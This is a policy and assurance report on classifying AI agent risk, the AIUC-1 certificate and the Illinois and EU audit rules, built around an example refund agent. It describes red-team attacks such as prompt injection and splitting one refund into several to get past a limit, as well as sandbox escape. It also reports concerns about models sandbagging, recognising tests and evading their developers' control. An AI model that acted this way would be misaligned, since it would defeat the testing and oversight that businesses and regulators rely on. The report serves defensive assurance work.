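Hsu and colleagues set the tier by autonomy and record the other risks beside it. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, combine autonomy, reversibility and blast radius. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System, though they write in their own names. Their starting point is a formula that banks use for loans, in which expected loss is the chance of default times the share of the money lost times the amount at stake. For an agent it becomes:

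expected harm ≈ chance of a harmful act × severity × blast radius

Autonomy enters through the number of steps between human checks. If each step has the same chance h of a harmful act and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one harmful act in T steps is 1 − (1 − h)^T. With h at 0.1 percent, this gives:

| Unchecked steps | Chance of at least one harmful act |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% |
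| 50 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 500 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

An agent that seems almost perfect at each step can thus be unsafe over a long run. Nagaraj and Lee write that doubling the number of steps more than doubles the risk when h is small, but their formula gives slightly less than double (9.5 against 4.9 percent), and the risk grows even more slowly as it approaches 100 percent. Their practical point still holds, because more unchecked steps always mean more risk.

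Human review helps only to the extent that reviewers catch harmful acts before they take effect. If a reviewer checks every step and stops nine in ten harmful acts, the risk over 500 steps falls from 39 to 4.9 percent, the same as for 50 steps without review.

Independence is a strong assumption, because a hidden instruction that an agent reads at step 3 can affect everything it does afterwards. Suppose one 50-step run in a thousand contains 50 harmful acts and the rest contain none. The average chance of harm per step is still 0.1 percent, but only 0.1 percent of runs contain any harm. The formula would then overstate how often runs go wrong and fail to show how much harm the bad runs contain.

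Nagaraj and Lee include reversibility in severity by multiplying the size of the harm by the share that the organisation can't recover. The recoverable share is the chance of noticing the harm in time multiplied by the chance of repairing it once noticed. If the retailer notices half of its wrong refunds in time and gets the money back in 40 percent of those cases, it recovers 20 percent.

In an invented example, the refund agent takes ten steps per email, each with a 0.1 percent chance of leading to a wrong refund, so about 1 percent of emails end in one. If each wrong refund is 500 euros and the retailer recovers 20 percent, it loses 400 euros per wrong refund, or about 4 euros per email on average. At 1,000 emails a day, the expected loss is about 4,000 euros a day. A tier based on this calculation would also reflect any increase in the refund limit.

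Nagaraj and Lee want the risk tier to determine how much containment an agent needs. But they don't name any tiers or set cut-offs, so the retailer would have to decide whether 4 euros per email calls for a form or an outside test.

The three factors also cannot simply be estimated separately and multiplied, because an attack can worsen all of them at once. Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 sessions of a customer-service agent, each with 12 steps. In an attacked session, the chance of a financially harmful act rose from 0.4 to 18 percent per step. By the step formula, this raises the chance of at least one such act per session from about 5 to 91 percent. The share of the harm that the company could recover fell from 85 to 25 percent, and the blast radius grew 2.5 times. Multiplying the averages gave an expected loss of 838 dollars per session, but the actual average in the simulation was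 1,775 dollars. Attacks occurred in 3 percent of all sessions but in 98 percent of the worst 1 percent of sessions.

These inputs are chosen, not measured, so the dollar figures don't describe real agents. But they show why an organisation shouldn't calculate a tier from a quiet month's logs. It needs some estimate of how the agent behaves under attack, which functional tests don't provide.

Tiers assigned to single agents also leave out the added risk when many agents share a model. In the same simulation, 256 independent agents each needed a reserve of $153 against bad outcomes, compared with $782 each if they shared one model, because a fault in that model affects all of them.

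### Can monitoring and reversal contain irreversible harm?

Nagaraj and Lee argue that against severe, irreversible harm, no amount of review or reversal is enough, and that an organisation must make the harmful act impossible, for instance by never giving the agent the permission it would need. Their example runs as follows:

1. A company tolerates an average financial loss of at most 2,500 dollars in the worst 1 percent of sessions.
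2. Some acts are irreversible and cost at least 50,000 dollars each. In the worst attack scenario for such acts, they occur in about 0.59 percent of sessions.
3. These sessions would fill about 59 percent of the worst 1 percent. The average loss there is therefore at least 0.59 × 50,000, or roughly 29,500 dollars.
4. Reversal cannot recover this money, and by assumption review cannot stop the act. However much the company spends on either, the loss stays far above 2,500 dollars.

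To stay within its limit at the lowest cost, the company in the example has to make about 99 percent of these acts impossible.

The arithmetic is right, and the conclusion is nearly true by definition for some controls. Nobody can reverse an irreversible payment, and an alarm that goes off after the payment is too late to stop it. But the fourth step's assumption about review is disputable. An employee who must approve a payment before it leaves can stop it, and Nagaraj and Lee concede that their result weakens if review can block the act.

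If each harmful act caused the minimum loss of 50,000 dollars, the employee would have to stop about 92 percent of the harmful payments to bring the calculated floor below 2,500 dollars. But many of the simulated losses were larger, and the average over the worst 1 percent was 147,979 dollars. At that average, the employee would have to stop about 98 percent. In their earlier simulation, Nagaraj and Lee did let reviewers block irreversible acts, with a 90 percent chance of stopping each harmful act they looked at, but about 660 such acts still occurred in a million sessions.

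So human approval may still be useful against irreversible harm, but when a single mistake costs 50,000 dollars or more, reviewers can miss very few bad requests. A company can test whether its reviewers are that good by planting bad requests. If they catch about 150 in a row, it can be 95 percent confident that they stop at least 98 percent. Few organisations are likely to have run such a test, and reviewers who get tired late in the day may not pass it.

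A claim that an agent cannot take an action needs testing, like any other claim about a control. The model assumes that a blocked action stays blocked, but an engineer can assign the wrong permission, and an agent may find another route to the same result.

For the refund agent, the total loss matters more than whether any single refund can be reversed. A daily cap that the refund tool enforces would be a preventive control, unlike the retailer's alert, which is only monitoring.

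### Release gates and a different place for the same agent

Under the MLCommons draft, a profile serves as evidence, and the bank decides separately whether the agent may run. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consultancy Capgemini, uses the profile itself as the permission to run. Its Agent Capability and Authorization Profile has seven sections, covering the agent's identity, setting, authority, controls, evidence, monitoring and approvals. Each section has a completion test, and the organisation must pass one "phase gate" before it builds the agent's controls and another before the agent goes live.

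At the gate before live operation, the controls must be in place and impossible to bypass in normal operation, and someone must have tested that staff can pause the agent, revoke its access and shut it down safely. The organisation also runs the agent in a realistic sandbox, including under simulated attack, and allows for the possibility that the agent behaves deceptively during the evaluation. Critical limits may not rely only on another AI system to check them, so the retailer would need more than a language model that screens emails for prompt injection.

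The risk tier determines how much evidence the agent needs, but the World Economic Forum tells organisations to use their existing risk scales and provides none of its own. It doesn't require an outside tester either. Two companies could pass the same gate with very different evidence, as long as each met the thresholds it set for itself.

Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, do define tiers. They sort agents by the likely consequences of failure:

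| Tier | Consequence | Their examples | Evidence before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Irreversible harm | Healthcare, critical infrastructure, legal systems | Formal safety analysis, independent red teaming, and a person who can intervene before harm becomes irreversible |
| High | Significant but recoverable | Code deployment, hiring, financial account management | Extensive structured tests and documented oversight |
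| Moderate | Limited | Research assistance, scheduling | Standard evaluations and automated monitoring |
| Low | Easy to verify | Information retrieval, drafts that a person reviews | A light self-assessment |

Syed and colleagues' framework has six phases, from specification to monitoring, with a gate after each. At the evaluation gate, testers report on red teaming, prompt injection and privacy attacks. The agent passes if no critical failure is unresolved, the results meet the thresholds and a responsible person accepts the remaining risks. Syed and colleagues stress that nobody has validated the framework empirically.

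Under these schemes the refund agent ends up in different places:

| Scheme | Basis of the class | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues | Autonomy, with setting, actions and controls stated beside it | T3, with permission to move money |
| Nagaraj and Lee | Unchecked steps, reversibility and blast radius | No named tier, but a high score while nothing caps the daily total |
| World Economic Forum | The organisation's own risk scale, plus three levels of deployment context | Context level 1, the simplest, because it works inside the retailer's systems |
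| Syed and colleagues | Consequence of failure | High by the examples, possibly Critical by the definition |

The uncertainty in the last row matters because one reviewer's reading of "recoverable" could determine whether outsiders ever test the agent. Syed and colleagues count financial account management among the recoverable cases, while Hsu and colleagues class the movement of funds as irreversible. If the retailer follows the first view, its own staff can do the testing, but if it takes irreversibility literally, the agent is Critical and needs independent red teaming.

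The World Economic Forum's context level depends partly on which other agents an agent deals with, a factor the other schemes largely leave out of their tiers. If customers start sending their own AI agents to claim refunds, the retailer's agent could move to level 3 because it would be dealing with agents from other organisations and platforms, even though its autonomy and refund limit would be unchanged.

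Classifications differ more for an agent that writes clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. Syed and colleagues place it in the Critical tier because it works in healthcare, although a doctor must review each note before it becomes final. Their Low tier includes drafts that a person reviews. Drafting for a person is also fully reversible under the action classes of Hsu and colleagues, who wrote for finance but think their approach could extend further. Both placements make sense, because a draft is harmless if the doctor reads it carefully but dangerous if the doctor signs it without reading it. The right tier therefore depends on evidence of how carefully the doctor reviews the notes, which a classification by sector or action doesn't supply.

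The Cloud Security Alliance has a scale of six autonomy levels. Such a scale helps an organisation decide how closely people need to watch an agent, but the organisation should not use it by itself to decide how much testing to pay for, because an agent's autonomy is little guide to what it can damage. For example, an agent that searches public documents all night without supervision may rank above one that prepares bank transfers for approval.

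### A profile for the refund agent

The following illustrative profile adapts the form proposed by Hsu and colleagues to a retailer. The retailer's tests and results are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of customer service |
| Autonomy tier | T3: decides alone up to 500 euros and hands larger claims to an employee |
| Setting | Email claims about the retailer's own orders |
| Permitted actions | Read emails and orders (A1); assess claims (A2); pass claims to an employee (A4); pay refunds up to 500 euros (A9) |
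| Prohibited actions | Change order records (A5); change permissions (A11); create other agents (A12) |
| Undecided | Write to customers (A7) |
| Floor | No order receives more than 500 euros without an employee's approval |
| Validity | One month, or until the model, tools, limits or instructions change |
| Status | Draft, because the agent failed the floor |

Filling in the form already shows that nobody has decided whether the agent may send emails from the mailbox it can access. An agent that can email customers could promise refunds it has no power to pay.

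Since the scheme prescribes no controls, the retailer has to choose which ones to require:

| Required control | Evidence held | Grade | Evidence missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to follow the refund policy | Text of the instructions | Recorded | Attempts to talk the agent into unjustified refunds, with the number of attempts and successes |
| Filter for prompt injection | Vendor's description | Recorded | Attacks with hidden instructions, with the same figures |
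| Limit of 500 euros per refund | A blocked claim for 501 euros; a week of attacks that never got a larger single payment through | Adversarially tested | A new test after each change to the refund tool |
| Cap per order and per day | None | Absent | The control itself, and then a test of it |
| Read-only access to orders | Settings of the credential | Recorded | An attempt to change an order |
| Sandbox | Configuration file | Recorded | Attempts to reach other systems |
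| Employee approval above 500 euros | The 501-euro claim reached an employee | Functionally tested | The share of planted bad claims that employees reject |
| Alert at 10,000 euros a day | Settings of the alert | Recorded | A trial alert, including one at night |
| Stop button | One successful trial in a test copy | Functionally tested | The time from alert to stop while the agent is paying at full speed |

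During the week of attacks, the limit on single payments held, but the tester got round it with the three sofa refunds. That breaks the floor and blocks the profile, even if the agent handled every honest claim correctly. The cause is a missing control, so the retailer has to build the cap, and more attacks on the existing limit would not help.

The cap also limits the money lost through the weaknesses in the last two rows. Suppose the agent can pay one refund every five seconds, and an employee needs ten minutes after the alert to reach the stop button. In that time the agent could pay 120 refunds, or 60,000 euros. A daily cap of 10,000 euros in the refund tool would stop the payments without anyone having to act, although on a busy day it would also delay legitimate refunds.

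Once the retailer has added the cap, it can sign a profile with a headline level of 1. The 500-euro limit has withstood attacks, but the evidence for most of the other controls is still documents and settings, and the lowest level sets the headline level. Hsu and colleagues would accept this as an honest Level 1 profile and leave the release decision to the retailer. The World Economic Forum's gate would require the retailer to run its remaining tests, including simulated attacks, and meet the thresholds for the agent's risk tier before release.

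## AIUC-1, a certificate that requires repeated attack tests

AIUC-1 is a certificate meant to prove that somebody competent has already attacked a vendor's AI agent to test it. A retailer buying a refund agent, for example, may want that proof if it has nobody on staff who can run such attacks before release. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-funded startup, launched the certificate in 2025 as a "SOC 2 for AI agents", according to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* by security executive Lenny Zeltser. To keep the certificate, a vendor must have its agent tested at least every three months, including with attacks such as prompt injection. Neither SOC 2 nor ISO/IEC 42001 requires such testing.

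AIUC revises the standard every quarter. The release of 15 July 2026 accompanies *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, AIUC's response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system. That release has 51 active requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. The January release had 49, which LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists. AIUC has since added two requirements, one on leaked passwords and keys and one on the security of code that agents write.

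Counts of "controls" vary because LatticeFlow uses the word for the requirements themselves, while AIUC uses it for the measures under each requirement. The July text lists roughly 120 measures that a company "should" take and 65 that it "may" take. AIUC's online registry specifies which controls are mandatory.

### From scoping to retests

| Stage | Who does it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The vendor, with AIUC and the auditor | A named product and a list of the requirements that apply to it |
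| Closing gaps | The vendor, with AIUC's help | Missing policies and safeguards are in place |
| Technical tests | AIUC | A list of weaknesses for the vendor to fix or reduce |
| Audit | An outside auditor, such as Schellman or BSI | A report on whether the vendor meets the requirements |
| Certificate | AIUC | Valid for twelve months |
| Retests | AIUC | New test results at least every three months |

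Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from the maker of a customer service agent, puts the time from scoping to certificate at four to ten weeks.

The vendor decides which agent to certify first, and the Cloud Security Alliance says that companies with several typically start with the riskiest. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor also decides what counts as one and which tools and data flows the certificate covers. AIUC proposed a definition to the FSB in July 2026, but the requirements it published that month don't contain one.

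AIUC selects the applicable requirements based on what the agent can do, how the vendor built it and where it runs. For a refund agent that writes no code, the tests of tool calls matter a great deal, but the requirement on secure code should matter little. If the vendor later lets the agent answer the phone, the agent should also tell callers at the start that they are talking to an AI system.

AIUC then helps the vendor close gaps. Schellman, the first accredited AIUC-1 auditor, says this help includes policies, working practices and technical safeguards. AIUC next tests the agent in production for prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe tool calls, invented answers and harmful output. According to Schellman, the tests use thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents.

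The auditors examine other evidence. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes BSI's part as an "Operational Controls Audit" of governance, policies, processes and operational controls. Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional accreditation, says the auditor must also review production code, configuration and logs. These are harder to fake than a policy. Coalfire (2026), a cybersecurity company, announced its provisional accreditation in May.

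Outside auditors check documents and systems, while AIUC, which issues the certificate, runs the attacks. AIUC is a third party to the vendor because it neither builds nor deploys the agent, but it may be testing safeguards that its own staff helped design a few weeks earlier. Schellman says it acts only as an assessor and does not advise the companies it audits.

### Documents, settings and attacks

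The 51 requirements can be sorted roughly by the kind of evidence that mainly satisfies them:

| Main evidence | Requirements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and records | 20 | Data policies, plans for failures, a list of places where data is processed |
| Settings, code or logs | 23 | Access limits, input filters, restrictions on tools |
| The vendor's own tests | 1 | Tests before significant changes go live |
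| Outside tests or simulated attacks | 7 | Prompt injection, forbidden tool calls, harmful answers |

The categories overlap because some requirements call for both a policy and a technical measure. Most of the requirements in the first two rows would count as "recorded" under the grades used in the refund agent's profile.

The attack tests cover more than their share of the requirements, seven out of 51, suggests, because AIUC often pairs a safeguard with a test of it. For example, D003 requires the vendor to restrict unsafe tool calls, and D004 requires it to appoint outside experts who try to get past those restrictions. Similar pairs cover harmful answers, answers outside the agent's purpose, invented facts and risks that the customer defines. Many of the other requirements don't need an attack test, since attacking something like a list of data centres would reveal little.

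In places, however, AIUC-1 relies too much on documents. To protect trade secrets, the only measure a company "should" take is to give users guidance, such as telling employees not to paste confidential material into AI systems. Technical detection of secrets in the agent's output is a "may". For catastrophic misuse, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, the vendor "should" have test results from the company that developed the underlying model. Even if thorough, those results don't cover the vendor's changes to the model's instructions and tools.

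Zeltser warns buyers that documentation alone can satisfy requirements on safety and society. The warning fits the society requirements well but the safety requirements less so, because AIUC requires three kinds of outside safety test each quarter. A buyer would still need to see what the testers tried.

### Which controls on the refund agent would testers attack?

AIUC's filing uses the example of a refund agent that might attempt an unauthorised refund or pick the wrong payment tool. The vendor first shows how it configured the tool's permissions, what limits apply and what the tool-call records contain. A tester then attempts unauthorised actions, access to restricted data and decisions outside the agent's purpose. The final record contains the acceptance criteria, findings, fixes, a retest and the remaining risk. The company that deploys the agent decides whether to accept that risk.

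Applied to the retailer's controls, the July requirements give a mixed picture:

| Control | What AIUC-1 asks for | Does it require a test? |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for prompt injection | Automatic filtering and detection of hostile input | Yes, attacks at least every quarter |
| Limit of 500 euros per refund | Checks on tool calls, with limits on rate or amount | Yes, through attempts at unauthorised actions |
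| Read-only access to orders | Data access limited to what the task needs | Yes, through attempts to reach restricted data |
| Sandbox | Optional | No |
| Employee approval above 500 euros | Optional | No |
| Alert | Alerts when the agent exceeds security boundaries | No |
| Stop button | Optional | No |

Permission limits get the most scrutiny, since the vendor has to show them and testers have to try to break them. Isolation gets less scrutiny. AIUC expects technical restrictions on what the agent can reach, such as network barriers, but a sandbox is among the measures that a company "may" add, and testers aren't required to try to escape from it. This is probably tolerable for the refund agent, because it runs no code of its own. A coding agent that runs the code it writes depends much more on its sandbox, so its buyer should ask for a separate escape test.

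The stop button is part of an optional requirement. A vendor that selects this requirement should let users pause or stop the agent and make the control accessible, for example with good colour contrast and keyboard navigation. No one has to press the button and measure how long the agent takes to stop. Yet in the same filing, AIUC recommends that the FSB include a tested way to pause or shut down an agent in its control objectives for banks. AIUC could make the same test mandatory in its own standard.

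It is uncertain whether the tests would catch the three refunds of 450 euros for one sofa. The requirement on tool calls mentions "rate limits and transaction caps", but in its example AIUC accepts evidence of "rate or transaction limits". Under the second wording, the retailer could present its limit on single refunds and never build a daily cap. A tester who looks for unauthorised actions would count the split refund as a failure only if somebody had defined the limit per order. The vendor can make sure that outside testers check for split refunds by adding them to its own list of risks, which the testers must cover each quarter. Otherwise, the testers have to think of split refunds themselves.

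Even a thorough test covers only the product that the vendor submitted. Suppose the vendor sets a default limit of 100 euros, and the retailer raises it to 500 and connects a different order database. The deployed agent now differs from the tested one in ways that affect how much a successful attack costs. AIUC told the FSB that a provider's certificates don't by themselves show that a bank has configured and controlled its own deployment properly, and that certification shouldn't be treated as a synonym for assurance.

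Changes by the vendor raise a similar problem. The standard calls for companies to define which changes need approval, including a new model, new guardrails or a shift of about 10 percent in test performance, and to test them internally before they go live. But the next outside test may be almost three months away. At 1,000 emails a day, the refund agent could process about 90,000 emails by then using a model that no outside tester has attacked.

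### Two thousand scenarios, but how many failures?

ai-era.pages.dev's *AIUC-1* (2026), an online reference page, lists three certified companies: the automation company UiPath, the voice company ElevenLabs and Intercom, which makes Fin. The figure most often attached to UiPath's certification is its number of test scenarios. Aguardic, a software vendor, puts it at more than 2,000, with further evaluations every quarter. Schellman, which audited UiPath, speaks of thousands of simulated scenarios that let the company validate its existing controls.

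That is far more testing than a form or a typical Type II sample involves, but the total doesn't show how well the agent did. If it failed 1 percent of 2,000 scenarios, the 20 failures would be a nuisance if they were slightly rude replies but should stop the release if they were unauthorised payments. A reader would also need to know how many scenarios involved tool calls and whether the vendor's fixes worked when the testers tried again.

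The standard doesn't settle these questions either, because its July requirements set no maximum failure rate or minimum number of attempts. For attacks such as prompt injection, they require companies to record test cases and outcomes, assign an owner to each finding and set deadlines for fixes according to severity. According to the summary of the podcast episode *AIUC-1*, in which AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani and a guest from Schellman discuss the standard, an agent either passes thousands of hostile scans or it doesn't. AIUC may well apply a strict threshold in its tests, but the requirements don't state one, so two certified agents could have quite different failure rates.

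Companies have a decent reason to keep some of this private, since a detailed list of successful attacks would help the next attacker. The standard also calls for restricted access to sensitive test material. But this reason doesn't apply to totals. A vendor could report that testers made 400 attempts to obtain an unauthorised refund, that six succeeded in the first round and that none did after the fix, without revealing how any of them worked. Quarterly figures would also show whether an agent was getting safer or whether attackers were catching up.

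The certificate alone doesn't include the scope, the version of the standard or the test results. For now, those details are in the audit report, which Fin tells buyers to ask for. Fin also warns that certification doesn't guarantee safety.

### An issuer that also tests and insures

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the attack tests, issues the certificate and sells insurance for certified agents. According to Schellman, AIUC also helps applicants prepare. Zeltser reports that another critic, Zack Korman, argues that combining these roles creates a conflict of interest at every step. For SOC 2, by contrast, AICPA sets the criteria and separate accounting firms do the examinations.

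Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings, where companies pay the agencies that rate them. That model contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. A certifier has a similar incentive to be lenient, because a vendor that fails may not come back next year. AIUC's founders answer that their insurance business gives them the opposite incentive, since AIUC would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. The podcast episode likewise says that insurance arranged through Lloyd's of London gives the tester "skin in the game".

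The reply is partly persuasive, because an insurer that covers a badly tested agent has to pay for losses, whereas a rating agency did not have to compensate investors when a bond it had rated highly defaulted. But the strength of the incentive depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears. Suppose that certifying a weak agent earns 50,000 euros in fees and raises expected insurance claims by 100,000 euros. An issuer that pays all the claims would expect to lose 50,000 euros and should refuse to certify the agent. If other insurers covered nine-tenths of the claims, the issuer would expect to pay 10,000 euros and gain 40,000 euros overall.

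The incentive also disappears for any certified agent whose owner buys no policy, and it weakens where a policy excludes certain losses or caps the payout. An insurer needs to know how risky each agent is so that it can charge the right premium, but it doesn't need every agent to be safe. AIUC therefore has a reason to run accurate tests, which is valuable, but a much weaker reason to fail a risky agent that it could charge more to insure. It has hardly any reason to publish the results, since a rival insurer could use them too.

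One advantage of a single tester is that vendors cannot shop around for an easier attack test, because AIUC runs it. They do choose their own auditor for the review of documents and settings, as companies do under SOC 2. Zeltser notes that promises of fast and easy audits have threatened the credibility of SOC 2 reports, and the same pressure applies to this part of AIUC-1.

The disadvantage is that every certified agent faces tests from the same source. If AIUC's scenarios omit split refunds, the tests will miss that weakness in every refund agent that has it. An attacker who finds it in one agent can then try it on the others, and the insurance claims could arrive together. AIUC acknowledges the general risk and warned the FSB that reliance on few assurance providers or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence".

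AIUC discloses its commercial interest in outside assurance and says that assessors' independence and conflicts of interest, testing methods, findings and limitations should be transparent. Its certificate would come closer to that standard if vendors published failure totals and if an organisation with no stake in the fees or the insurance repeated a sample of the tests, even a small one. For example, if AIUC reported no successful attacks on an agent and an outside team then got it to issue twenty unauthorised refunds in a week, buyers would know not to rely on the original tests.

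### What a buyer should ask for

Even if a product has a valid certificate, the retailer may learn little from it about the refund agent it is about to deploy. Zeltser advises buyers to identify which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. A vendor certified in January could still hold a valid certificate in November even if its latest tests found a serious weakness.

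The retailer should ask how many attacks testers tried, how many succeeded, and whether the tests covered its own risks, such as a customer requesting several small refunds on one order or someone stopping the agent while it is paying. If the vendor also offers insurance, the retailer should check whether the policy pays when a customer tricks the agent, how much it pays, and whether raising the refund limit voids the coverage.

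The vendor's test records should include any attempt at split refunds. They may not include a trial of the stop button, because AIUC-1 doesn't require one, but the retailer can run one in an afternoon with a test copy of the payment system and a stopwatch.

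## Audits that the law requires of AI developers

AIUC-1 certification, with its quarterly attack tests, is voluntary, but from 2028 Illinois will require the companies that train the largest AI models to undergo an annual audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. California and New York had already passed laws that make large developers disclose how they manage severe risks. As Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Illinois goes further by also making developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance.

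Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's commentary, describes SB 315 as a step from self-reported compliance to independent verification. An auditor might check only whether a company kept its promises, or might also test whether its safeguards stop an agent that tries to bypass them.

### Who has to hire an auditor

The duty falls on "large frontier developers". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines these as companies that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Few companies are likely to meet both conditions. The online retailer doesn't, and neither does its vendor if the vendor builds the refund agent on another company's model.

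The Act also deals with far larger harms than wrong refunds. It covers "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
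- a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as theft if a person did it, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
- a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

The last two mostly concern agents, although the Act has no separate category for them. The Act also covers agents that a developer uses only internally, which may work on the company's code and servers long before customers can use the same model. The developer must explain how it manages the risk that such a model gets around the company's oversight.

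According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later. A company that first qualifies after that has 90 days to comply. The Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, reports that lawmakers clarified what qualifications auditors need, what the audit covers and how company secrets are protected after Anthropic and others raised concerns.

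### Does the auditor test the safeguards?

The auditor must check whether the developer followed its own framework and assess its internal controls, but no clause requires anyone to test a safeguard by attacking it.

Each large developer must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes its approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, measures against the risks, and the use of third parties to assess whether those measures work. The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied with this part of the Act, including the duty to comply with its framework. The report must explain any material deviations and assess the internal controls in detail, including whether the company has given responsibility and authority to senior staff.

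An attack test is therefore compulsory only if the developer promises one. Suppose one developer states in its framework that it monitors its internal agents and reviews the monitoring once a year. The auditor could confirm the review from the minutes of a single meeting. Suppose another developer promises that, before each major release, an outside team will spend three weeks trying to get forbidden actions past the monitor. Its auditor would need to see the team's report, and if there was none, the developer would have broken its framework.

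The second developer has taken on more legal risk than the first. Breaking its own framework can cost a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, so it has a reason to keep its promises vague. Publication partly counters this incentive, because customers and journalists can compare frameworks, and a company that makes a material change to its framework must publish a justification within 30 days. But the Act sets no minimum for how often or how rigorously anyone must test a control.

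An auditor could still go further and test the controls, because the Act requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and a detailed assessment of internal controls could reasonably include testing. It is uncertain whether auditors will do this, since SOC 2 auditors also work under established standards and mostly check records.

Whether an auditor can test the controls may depend on what it can access. The auditor can see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The Act doesn't mention access to a running model, the monitoring system or staff for interviews. An auditor could argue that these are necessary, but the developer could answer that "materials" means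 documents.

The Act forbids retaliation against employees who report a serious danger or a violation to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company, but it doesn't extend this protection to reports made to the outside auditor. An engineer who tells the auditor that a monitor was off for a month would have to rely on other laws or the company's goodwill for protection.

The audit isn't a condition for releasing a model either. Before or at release, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how much outside evaluators took part, but it can apparently comply by reporting that none did. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of roughly 110 days between major model releases. At that pace, a developer would release about three models between annual audits.

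### What the public sees

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger public safety, national security or its own cybersecurity, but it must describe and justify what it removed as far as those concerns allow.

The state attorney general and the emergency management agency receive the redacted copy too. The Act exempts unredacted reports they hold from freedom-of-information requests, so lawmakers apparently expected them to have some. But it gives them no clear right to demand an unredacted report.

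The report must also state the auditor's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed. Unless the developer redacts this part, outsiders will be able to tell whether the auditor tested a safeguard or only read about it.

### The EU sorts AI by use

The EU AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems by what people use them for. It bans a few uses, imposes strict duties on "high-risk" ones, requires disclosure for some others and leaves the rest largely unregulated. High-risk uses include ranking job applicants, judging whether people can repay a loan and deciding who gets public benefits.

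For most of these uses, the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) may do the assessment itself. It checks its own quality management and technical documentation against the Act and signs a declaration that the system complies. Biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, need an outside assessor unless the provider has fully applied the official technical standards. AI that keeps a regulated product safe, such as a lift, goes through the outside assessment that product law already requires.

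Even when a provider assesses its own high-risk system, Article 9 requires it to test the system before release, against measures and thresholds that it set beforehand, and to establish that the system meets the Act's other requirements. Under Article 14, a person must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. Under Article 15, the system must resist attempts by outsiders to change its behaviour, including with inputs designed to make the model err. A provider probably can't establish either without pressing the button and trying some hostile inputs. But the provider chooses the attackers and the number of attempts, and when it assesses itself, it also judges the result.

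An EU amendment of July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Separate duties have applied since August 2025 to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Article 55 then requires the developer to carry out and document adversarial testing. This is the Act's most explicit requirement for such testing, but it applies to the model, and much of an agent's risk comes from its tools and permissions.

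| System | Place in the EU AI Act | Who assesses it | Attack tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | Not high-risk, but customers must know that they are dealing with AI | No assessment required | None required |
| Agent that ranks job applicants | High-risk | The provider | Implied by the duty to resist attacks |
| Agent that identifies people by their faces | High-risk, where the use is legal at all | The provider or an outside body | Implied by the same duty |
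| Large general-purpose model inside any of them | Systemic risk | Its developer | Required explicitly |

The Act thus requires attack testing only for the model inside the refund agent, and that testing looks for society-wide dangers. It doesn't require anyone to test whether a customer can get three refunds for one sofa. If the retailer raised the agent's limit to 50,000 euros, the agent would stay in the same category because its purpose would not have changed.

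Sorting systems by purpose also works badly for an agent that can do almost any office task. Its provider may sell it as a general assistant, which isn't a high-risk use. If a customer then uses it to rank job applicants, Article 25 makes that customer the provider of a high-risk system, and the customer takes on all the testing duties. Many customers may not notice that they have become providers.

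A voluntary code of practice gives developers of general-purpose models more detail on testing. According to Apollo Research (2026), which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, the code calls for scientifically rigorous evaluations and for methods that reduce the risk of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. Developers must also leave a safety margin for what the tests miss. Apollo Research warns that recent models sometimes recognise that they are being tested.

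The code also calls for internal assurance. As Gomez and colleagues explain, developers that sign it must assign responsibility for assessing whether their risk management is adequate, and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body. They can choose who does this work, including their own staff.

### California's bills and the White House accord

Two California bills deal with the auditors themselves. In its early 2025 text, SB 813 would let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and a certificate would help a developer defend itself in some lawsuits over injury or damage. This would encourage developers to seek certification voluntarily, but also to pick the most lenient certifier, so the rigour of certification would depend on how strictly the attorney general supervised the certifiers. AB 1405, in its 2025 text, would create a public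 register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them. The register would make bad auditors easier to trace, but it would not set requirements for what an audit must test.

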